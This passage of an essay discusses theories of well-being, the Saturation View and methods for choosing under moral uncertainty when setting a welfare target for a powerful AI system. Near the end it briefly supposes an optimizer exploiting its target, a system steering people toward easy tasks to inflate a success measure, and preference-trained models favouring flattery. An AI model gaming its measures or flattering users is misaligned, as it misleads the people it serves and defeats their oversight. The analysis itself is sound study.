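The pessimistic result comes mainly from multiplying the values of different goods instead of adding them. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend this with the example of people who do well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression. Their well-being may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best life. But pain also spoils sleep, work and friendships, so the example may show only that one problem causes others. Many list theorists would say that a life with friends and knowledge but no art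 loses only the value of art. Multiplying is more plausible for the number of minds and the welfare of each. If a hedonist is right that the pebble minds have almost no welfare, creating more of them adds little value.

The assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful, because a society that reasons carefully about digital minds will probably also reason carefully about well-being, so success on one factor should tend to accompany success on others. Moorhouse himself notes, in the discussion of a forum summary of the essay, that correlation can greatly raise the expected value without improving the average of any factor. The table's second row shows the extreme case, in which the expected value is more than five times as high. The model also allows every factor to fall almost to zero. If none could fall below 0.5, the expected value would be 0.24.

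The number of factors affects how much a correct theory of well-being would be worth. If well-being were one of five factors, getting it exactly right would double the expected value to about 0.06. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the summary, objected that if value is this fragile, any improvement still leaves many other factors wrong. MacAskill agreed that this would be a problem with a hundred factors but thought five might be few enough to make the effort worthwhile.

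### Why most views demand nearly the best

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for their conclusion without the product model. They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future is half as good as the best feasible one if it is as good as a 50% chance of the best one and a 50% chance of near-term extinction. In their forum summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; finm is Moorhouse's username), they apply this test to a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, all free and wonderfully happy. Intuitively, they would much rather have this utopia for certain than a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that this intuition is probably mistaken.

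Suppose first that value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization uses well, as it does for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Each parcel of matter contributes separately to the total, so the best future repeats the most valuable arrangement of matter everywhere. A civilization that uses every galaxy but gets only 1% of the possible value from each parcel gets 1% overall.

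The target is narrow only if most uses of resources fall far below the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this because they think value per unit of resources has a fat tail, as wealth and city sizes do. Suppose, for example, that the natural logarithm of value per unit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 (a lognormal distribution). The use at the 99.99th percentile is then about 41 times as valuable as the median, and only about one use in 800 is at least half as valuable as that. If value per unit varied as little as adult height, nearly every use would be good enough.

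There is little evidence for a fat tail. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Moorhouse and MacAskill also quote Dostoevsky, who said a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, though they suspect he exaggerated. These reports describe how intense humans remember their experiences being, but the argument depends on how much value different possible minds would produce from the same resources, which nobody has measured.

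They add that anyone unsure whether the tail is fat should have a fat-tailed expectation. That is correct about the expected distribution, but the target may still not be narrow. If there is an even chance that value per unit varies as little as height does, there is about an even chance that ordinary uses are good enough.

A civilization would also search for the most efficient minds by its own theory, rather than choose how to use its resources at random, and it might do extremely well by that standard. A fat tail makes its choice of theory matter more, because the best design for pleasure is unlikely to be among the few that are nearly best for knowledge or friendship.

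Some people avoid these conclusions by holding that value has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most versions are demanding anyway:

- If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of other beings, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the curve is nearly a straight line, so value is again proportional to resources.
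- If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and good and bad things have separate limits, a little suffering does great damage. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star achieves half of the possible good, and one star's worth of suffering does equal harm. A civilization spread over 10²² stars then falls below half of the possible value if one part in 10²² of it is bad.
- If the limit applies to humanity's good minus its bad, many futures are nearly as good as the best. But a million galaxies of suffering, balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, would then be as bad as extinction, and adding a single common-sense utopia would make the whole future mostly great.

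Moorhouse and MacAskill find this last jump implausible. OscarD, a reader of the summary, suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population that rises more and more slowly. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the jump, but said the view would still have to ignore the rest of the universe and might favor human extinction, since it sets no limit on how bad a future can be.

The shape of the curve therefore affects how much the choice between the three civilizations matters. If there is no limit, the hedonist thinks the striving civilization wastes more than 99.9% of its potential. If pleasure has a low limit that both civilizations far exceed, the hedonist thinks they are about equally good. Even with a limit, the hedonist sees no value in the pebble civilization if its minds feel nothing.

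### A theory that values variety

If one kind of life produces the most welfare per unit of energy, adding up welfare favors copying that life as many times as possible. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. The problem affects all three theories, since even the striving civilization might find one best life and repeat it.

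MacAskill compares two worlds with equally large populations. In Variety, people lead very different lives, all of them excellent. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Two common principles imply that Homogeneity is better:

1. A change that benefits some people and harms no one is an improvement, so Variety would be better if everyone in it were as well off as its best-off person.
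2. Two worlds with the same number of people at each level of welfare are equally good, so this improved Variety is exactly as good as Homogeneity.

Homogeneity must therefore be better than the original Variety. MacAskill thinks this is wrong, and that the value of a world depends on what its lives are like as well as how good they are.

In the Saturation View, possible experiences form a map on which similar ones lie close together. Each good experience adds its welfare to its own place on the map and to the places around it. The value of a place rises with the welfare there, but more and more slowly as it nears an upper limit. Suffering works the same way on a separate map. The value of a world is the total for good experiences minus the total for bad ones.

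A toy version uses a grid of nine squares, with one kind of barely good or barely bad experience in the middle and eight stronger kinds around it. A strong experience divides its welfare equally among its own square and all the squares that touch it, including diagonally. A square that receives *x* units is worth *x*/(*x* + 1). Suppose a world has 540 units of welfare, all from the kind in the middle of one side. That kind reaches six squares, which get 90 units each, so the world is worth 6 × 90/91, or 5.93. If the 540 units are instead divided equally among the eight strong kinds, all nine squares receive some, and the world is worth 8.83. Ten times as much welfare from the single kind would be worth only 5.99.

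The full version discounts copies less. Each kind of experience covers only a tiny part of the map, and copies count almost fully until there are enormous numbers of them, so two identical blissful lives are worth nearly twice as much as one.

The view changes how to add up welfare, but it needs a theory of well-being to supply the welfare scores, so it doesn't reconcile the rival theories. MacAskill normally applies it to experiences, but Forethought's draft allows the units to be whole lives or satisfied preferences instead. A hedonist who adopted it would want many kinds of bliss, a desire theorist many kinds of satisfied desire, and an objective list theorist many kinds of real achievement.

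Valuing variety might still bring their ideal futures somewhat closer together. A hedonist would have a reason to include the joys of discovery and friendship as well as bliss. But an imaginary discovery can feel just like a real one, so the hedonist could use experience machines to produce these joys, and the list theorist would object as before. In a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill adds that the view makes the best futures harder to reach. Even a future of joyful and diverse lives could miss most of the possible value if all those lives resembled human ones.

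Some theories of well-being may limit copying even without the Saturation View. A reader of the follow-up suggested that if friendship is good in itself and requires friends to differ, copies of one person can't have the best lives. A civilization that wanted to repeat the best arrangement would then have to copy whole communities. The reader found endless copies of an improved Earth much less troubling than endless copies of one person.

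### Variety that nobody enjoys

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that replacing the world Homogeneity with the world Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. The people in either world may not know or care how varied their world is.

MacAskill replies that variety is part of the pattern of value in the world and needn't benefit anyone. Requiring every improvement to benefit someone would also exclude any value that art, knowledge or nature has apart from welfare. His reply is consistent, but it makes variety something other than well-being. A hedonist, for example, could accept it only by allowing that a world can be better without anyone in it feeling better.

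His second reply compares a universe to a life. Most of us would prefer a long life of many wonderful experiences to endless repetition of the single best one, even though some moments of the varied life would be less good. He argues that if the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, the same preference should apply to the whole universe. But nobody lives through all the lives in a universe and can be glad of their variety, as a person can with the moments of one life.

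Even the preference about a single life may be unreliable. In the comments on MacAskill's (2026) forum post *The Saturation View*, Paolo Lammens argues that people count variety twice. If boredom makes repeated lives worse, the welfare scores of those lives should already include the loss. MacAskill stipulates that the repeated experience never becomes boring, but Lammens doubts that anyone can really imagine this, because nothing in human life resembles it. People misread the experience machine in a similar way, so this casts serious doubt on the view's main intuition.

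### Suffering that counts for less

If good experiences add less and less value as they accumulate, bad ones may add less and less harm. In the toy version, the first unit of suffering on a square lowers the world's value by 0.5, but the hundredth lowers it by only about 0.0001. Tobias Häberli, another commenter on the forum post, points out that torture is just as bad for its victim even if others have already suffered something similar. Häberli also finds it strange that the importance of someone's pain could depend on distant aliens whose experiences nobody here can ever know about.

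MacAskill regards this problem, which he calls "cheap suffering", as the strongest argument against the view. He could avoid it by letting suffering add up without limit while keeping the limit on happiness, but then enough barely bad lives would outweigh any number of blissful ones, and tiny risks of immense suffering would dominate every decision. He argues that any view that limits badness and ranks gambles by expected value has much the same implications as cheap suffering. If copies count almost fully until there are astronomical numbers of them, the problem arises only in extreme cases. That makes it less urgent for decisions today, but the view is meant for civilizations large enough to produce such cases.

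Some readers denied that varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated. MacAskill's intuition on this is weak, and he suggests that the view could treat all suffering as one kind. Variety would then not affect how bad a hell was. But if suffering still counted for less as it accumulated, each person's pain would reduce the importance of everyone else's, however different it was.

### Whether anyone can work out the best future

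Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects ranking futures by a formula. It argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways. It draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought that people need varied situations to develop their abilities, and on Mill, who defended "experiments in living" because nobody can know in advance which life will suit whom. It also cites Karl Popper's argument that we can't anticipate today what we will learn only tomorrow. A theorist who maps all valuable experiences today is claiming knowledge that people can gain only by living through those experiences.

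The Saturation View is open to this criticism because MacAskill chose parts of it to produce the answers he wanted. For instance, the draft assumes that barely good experiences can cover only a limited part of the map, so no number of them outweighs a world of excellent ones. Lammens calls this arbitrary, since dull lives might be as varied as wonderful ones. MacAskill gives some independent reasons for the assumption, such as that a flash of creative insight can't be barely pleasant. But he also defends it because it fits our considered judgments about which worlds are better, and he acknowledges that the map is a mathematical device for producing a plausible theory.

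MacAskill already accepts much of the institute's point about knowledge. In the introduction to Forethought's series, he writes that we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a condition in which society can guide itself toward near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Ranking imaginary futures is compatible with this, as long as nobody builds one of them because of its rank. Cosmos Institute also grants that some futures are much better than others, so it can't object to every comparison.

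Experiments in living work best when people can tell whether a life suits them and can leave if it doesn't. Designed minds could make such experiments useless as evidence. Every mind in the bliss civilization would feel wonderful, and every mind in the pebble civilization would want its life to continue, so each outcome would seem to confirm the theory behind it. A civilization could learn from the experiment only if it included some minds that nobody had designed to like the result.

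## Choosing a welfare target for a powerful AI system

A developer who doesn't know which theory of well-being is true could aim an AI system at a mixture of pleasure, satisfied desires and other goods, and accept that the result won't be best on any theory. This works well if the system can provide each good without giving up much of the others, and badly otherwise. The main methods for choosing under moral uncertainty differ on how poor a mixture can be before another option is better, and under strong optimization a mixture can fail in much the same way as a single target. AI companies' published rules tell models to care about users' well-being but don't commit them to a theory of it.

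### Four futures

Suppose the developer can steer toward one of four futures. *Bliss*, *satisfied preferences* and *rich lives* are each built to suit one theory, and resemble the bliss, pebble and striving civilizations respectively, though the people with rich lives are often tired and frustrated. In the *mixture*, people enjoy most of their days, get much of what they want, and know and achieve a fair amount. The table shows each future's score on each theory, as a share of the best outcome on that theory. The numbers are illustrative.

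| Future | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Satisfied preferences | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Rich lives | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mixture | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

If the developer thinks the three theories are equally likely, the mixture has the highest average score, although nobody who was sure of one theory would choose it. But if the mixture scores only 0.35 on each theory, it has the lowest average and rich lives have the highest. The mixture ties with rich lives at 0.50, and whether a real mixture would score above or below that depends on how much of each good must be given up to get more of the others.

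Confidence in one theory can also change the result. Suppose the developer splits any remaining confidence equally between the other two theories. Bliss then ranks above the mixture once confidence in hedonism exceeds 57%, and rich lives do once confidence in objective-list theory exceeds 47%.

A simpler rule would be to follow whichever theory seems most likely. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that this rule depends on how finely one divides the theories. Someone with 60% credence in list theories, spread evenly over six versions, and 20% in each of the other two theories would have to ignore lists, because each version gets only 10%. Choosing the future most likely to be best avoids this problem if all six versions favor the same future. But it would never mean choosing the mixture, even if the mixture scored 0.99 on every theory,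 because it isn't best on any of them.

### The problem of a common scale

The averages in the table come from a method that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The developer multiplies each theory's score for a future by their credence in that theory, adds the results and picks the future with the highest total. This method treats uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts, and it accounts for how much is at stake under each theory. It requires the theories to share a common scale, because a hedonist's 0.4 and a list theorist's 0.4 may not be the same amount of value.

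The first table assumes that the best future on each theory is equally valuable. Other assumptions give other winners:

| Assumption | Bliss | Satisfied preferences | Rich lives | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every theory's best future is worth 1 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Hedonism's best is worth 3, the others' 1 | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Pleasure is worth the same to hedonists and list theorists | 0.70 | 1.03 | 6.83 | 4.40 |

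The last row sets the scale by the value of pleasure alone, on which hedonists and list theorists might agree. If bliss contains nothing else of value, it is worth 1 on both theories. But bliss is worth only 0.05 as much as the list theorist's best future, so that future must be worth 20. List theory then dominates the decision simply because it recognizes more kinds of value.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* discusses the same difficulty using three utilitarian views that differ over whether value has an upper or lower limit. It compares two plans. The cautious plan offers a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold plan offers a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Which plan is rated higher depends on how the three views' scores are put on a common scale. If the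 difference in value between extinction and the best future is set to be the same for all three views, the cautious plan is rated much higher, and the bold plan is rated far worse than extinction. If each view's scores are given the same variance, the two plans are rated nearly equal. If the views are compared in pairs, starting from the choices on which they agree, the bold plan is rated clearly higher.

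Moorhouse and MacAskill think it implausible to tie the scale to the best possible future, as the first table does. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to discover that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On such a scale, this discovery would have cut the weight of views without an upper limit to less than a billionth of what it had been, even for choices whose effects hadn't changed.

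The same thing can happen with pleasure. Suppose engineers find a way to make bliss ten times as good by hedonist standards, without improving the other futures. On hedonism, the mixture now scores only 0.06 and rich lives 0.02. The averages become 0.42 for the mixture and 0.44 for rich lives, while bliss stays at 0.38. So discovering that far more pleasure is possible would lead the developer to choose rich lives, which is hard to defend. But a fixed scale has the opposite problem, often called fanaticism. A developer with only 1% credence in hedonism, and the rest split equally, would have to choose bliss if hedonism's best future were worth more than about 130 times the other theories' best futures.

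### Voting and bargaining between theories

Newberry and Ord try to avoid measuring the theories on a common scale by imagining a moral parliament, an idea Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the developer's credence in it. The delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This assumption gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to minorities.

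If the delegates in the developer's parliament made no deal, each group would vote for its own favorite. They would expect a one-in-three chance of each favorite, which is worth 0.43 to the hedonists, 0.47 to the desire theorists and 0.38 to the list theorists. All three groups would therefore accept a mixture worth 0.60 to each of them and reject one worth 0.35.

A parliament that compared the futures two at a time by majority vote would choose even the 0.35 mixture, which has the lowest average, because two-thirds of the delegates prefer it to each of the other futures. Majority preferences can also be circular, as the advice to the monk was. The parliament doesn't need a common scale, but it does need voting rules, and Newberry and Ord acknowledge that political theorists haven't settled which to use.

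*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) replaces voting with bargaining. The method starts from a disagreement point, which is the value each theory assigns to the outcome without a deal. It then multiplies the theories' gains over that point, giving more weight to theories with higher credence, and picks the option with the highest product. Changing the units of one theory's scale multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking of the options stays the same.

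Suppose the disagreement point is the lowest score among the four futures under each theory: 0.1 for hedonism, 0.1 for desire theory and 0.05 for list theory. With equal credences, the product for the 0.60 mixture is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.14. Rich lives get 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.019, and the other two futures get zero because each has the lowest score under at least one theory. Bargaining also favors compromise more than averaging does. If the mixture were worth 0.45, its average would be lower than that of rich lives, but its product would be higher, at 0.049 compared with 0.019.

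That result depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to reach a deal. Theories don't negotiate, so no fact settles what that outcome would be. If it is an equal chance of each theory's favorite option, desire theorists can expect 0.47 and would reject the mixture, which gives them 0.45.

The result of bargaining between theories also depends on how the system divides up its decisions. Suppose a hospital's AI system has to decide how much pain relief to give a patient and whether to tell her an upsetting truth. Hedonists care a lot about the pain and slightly prefer to keep the truth from her. List theorists care a lot about the truth and slightly prefer less medication, so that she can think clearly. If the system treats this as one decision, the best compromise is strong pain relief and the truth. If it treats the choices separately, it can't trade one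 against the other, and with equal credence in each theory, the bargaining solution is a coin toss for each choice.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that some version of averaging is better overall. Gustafsson makes a related objection in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. Methods that do not compare value across theories, including those that give each theory's scores equal variance, can lead to a series of choices that every theory ranks below the opposite choices. This gives developers a reason to use a common scale even if they find every such scale arbitrary.

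### Dividing resources and trading

The developer could instead give each theory a share of the resources. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this approach attractive for donations. Someone torn between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens might fund each in proportion to their credence in the view that favors it. If value grows in proportion to resources, giving each theory a third of the resources yields the same scores as the lottery: 0.43, 0.47 and 0.38. All three scores are higher than those of the 0.35 mixture and lower than those of the 0.60 mixture.

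A simple split can also be disastrous, as Kaczmarek and colleagues show with a case about a flooding mine. Ten giraffes are in one shaft and 20 canaries in another, and there is time to block only one shaft fully with bricks. One moral view counts every animal equally and favors saving the canaries, while another counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe and favors saving the giraffes. Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills all the animals, but doing nothing saves 60% of them and achieves 80% of the best result on both views. Splitting resources can also make efforts cancel out, as when a donor funds both a fertility program and a contraception program.

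A system could split a population between theories of well-being more easily than it could split one person's life between them. It could let some communities pursue pleasure and others scholarship. But if it gave the music teacher a drug on weekdays that made her content with everything, and sent her to a demanding cello master at weekends, the drug might remove her reason to practice, and practicing might make her less content.

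Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people with different values could often do much better by trading than by using only their own shares of resources. Suppose most people would be almost fully satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority of utilitarians want to fill as many galaxies as possible. If the minority takes all the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. Groups can also share resources by producing what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "hybrid goods". For example, hedonists and list theorists who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. The 0.60 mixture is a hybrid good, and each theory's gain from trade is 0.60 minus what it would get from a third of the resources.

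Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful about views on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources. If the most efficient mind for pleasure and the most efficient mind for knowledge are both very specific designs, a combined design may give each side little more than it would get by using its own share of the resources. People with similar views can have the least to trade. Two hedonists who disagree about which experience is best would compete for the same matter, but either could easily make a deal with someone who only wants to preserve beautiful nebulae.

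Another danger is that a group indifferent to suffering could threaten to cause it unless others hand over resources. On views that count suffering heavily, even a few threats carried out could outweigh much of the good. Trade also requires real people who hold the different views and have some power. If one company controls the system and only imagines what people with other views would accept, they have no way to refuse a bad deal.

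### A mixture is also a target

Every method so far assumes that the developer can list the possible futures and score them correctly. A powerful optimizer would also search for futures that aren't on the list. Suppose the developer tells it to maximize the average of the three scores, expecting to get the mixture. The optimizer could instead create blissful minds that want only bliss. That future would score 1 for pleasure, 0.9 for desire and 0.05 for objective goods, an average of 0.65, so it beats the mixture even though it contains almost no objective goods. Including desire in the target therefore does little to prevent such a future.

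The developer could instead rank futures by their lowest score. The blissful minds then get 0.05 and the mixture ranks higher. But under this rule, a low score on any one theory can rule out a future, however unlikely the theory is, and a future that scores 0.61 on all three theories ranks above one that scores 1, 1 and 0.60. The rule also fails if the measures are wrong, a weakness it shares with the program that learned happiness from examples. If the system counts imaginary friends as friends, it might give the blissful minds 0.9 for objective goods, and they would rank above the mixture under this rule too.

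The objection is therefore correct, but it applies to every fixed target, and usually more strongly to targets with only one good. A system that maximizes only pleasure has no reason to preserve anything else, while one that maximizes three well-measured goods loses some of its score if it eliminates one of them. A mixture with good measures and a rule against very low scores would prevent some of the worst outcomes. It can't prevent failures that affect all its measures at once, so a developer might also want to avoid relying too heavily on any target.

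### Whether the goods would keep reinforcing one another

Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities are more hopeful about combining the goods. In *Positive Alignment*, they argue that AI developers should aim to promote human flourishing as well as prevent harm, and that AI systems should support the virtuous cycle in which good character leads to happiness.

A system that could produce happiness directly would have no reason to go through the rest of the cycle. If its target were good character, it would have less of a shortcut, but it could still neglect a person's happiness once she had enough of it to behave well. Under strong optimization, the goods would stay linked only if producing them together still took fewer resources than producing them separately, or if the target required all of them.

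*Positive Alignment* describes the dimensions of flourishing as linked in a cycle, but it doesn't claim that these links would hold under extreme optimization. It acknowledges that the dimensions "do not reliably align with one another" and trade off differently across cultures and stages of life. A good life may include struggle and even suffering, and the paper warns that a system trained on a single proxy, such as happiness or productivity, could distort the lives it is supposed to improve.

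The proposed measures of flourishing include changes in a person's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. Another is whether someone who completes a task with the system's help can later do it alone. This is harder to fake than a satisfaction rating because the person can try the task without the system. But a system that maximized the success rate could steer people toward easy tasks, so even this measure works best when the system isn't maximizing it.

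### Choosing later, choosing less, or letting others choose

*Positive Alignment* would leave much of the choice to users and communities. One user could ask an assistant to hold her to her long-term goals, while another could ask it just to follow instructions. The paper also describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a representative sample of 1,000 people to help write principles for a model. The resulting model was less biased on several measures and did equally well on standard tests.

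Letting people choose protects them from a developer's mistaken theory and respects their autonomy, which most lists of goods include. But a persuasive system can influence what people choose, and nobody can ask minds that don't exist yet. If people choose collectively, a majority could ban something that matters only to a minority, and Forethought notes that the same procedure can give different results depending on when people use it. Letting people choose also isn't neutral between theories, since a hedonist might expect people to turn down the most pleasant lives.

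A second approach is to keep the choice revisable. Suppose the developer starts with the 0.35 mixture and has some chance of later learning which theory is true and switching to that theory's best future. If that chance is above 23%, the mixture, though poor, is a better bet than permanent rich lives. Revisable rich lives would be better still, so the advantage comes from the chance to revise rather than from the mixture. Some futures make revision unlikely, since minds in constant bliss might have neither the ability nor the wish to reconsider, whereas people with rich lives would still argue about what makes a life good.

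The developer could also limit how hard the system optimizes. The system might cure diseases and reduce poverty, which are good on all three theories, but not design new kinds of minds. How much value this would lose depends on how value adds up. In the example from *No Easy Eutopia*, a common-sense utopia has 80% of the value of the best future on the two views that put an upper bound on value. On the unbounded view it has only 0.01%, so stopping there forever would lose almost all the value that could be achieved.

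The three approaches work better together. A temporary limit gives up much less than a permanent one, because people can lift it once they know more. A limit also keeps the system to lives that people can judge for themselves, so their choices are better informed. For a developer who is deeply unsure about well-being, a limited system that people can correct seems safer than any fixed formula, at least while mistakes are easier to make than to undo. The main objection is that a developer who waits may lose control to someone less cautious.

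### What AI companies have published

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". It also wants Claude to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests", and to balance this against what the user wants now.

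Each theory is compatible with that instruction. A hedonist could read long-term flourishing as pleasure over a lifetime, a desire theorist as getting what one most wants on reflection, and a list theorist as friendship, knowledge and health. The wording does rule out a crude version of desire theory, on which whatever the user asks for is best for the user.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, mainly covers how a model should handle conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. According to *Positive Alignment*, a December 2025 update also instructs models to love humanity, be curious and be warm. These character traits don't specify what a warm assistant should want for the person it is helping. OpenAI has surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of the document where public opinion differed from its policy, though it rejected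 some proposals as too risky. China takes a more centralized approach and legally requires generative AI to follow "core socialist values", which are a political standard rather than a theory of individual well-being.

*Positive Alignment* leaves it to future versions of these documents to decide which dimensions of well-being a model should support. Leaving this open does little harm when an assistant helps someone sleep better or find a doctor. It would matter more for a system that could redesign a person's desires, because "long-term flourishing" could then justify very different changes.

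A company's training methods may favor one theory of well-being even if its rules don't. Training on people's choices between answers, for example, makes preferences the main evidence of value. *Positive Alignment* warns that people may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. A model trained heavily on such choices could end up serving immediate desires, even if the company's published rules favor flourishing.
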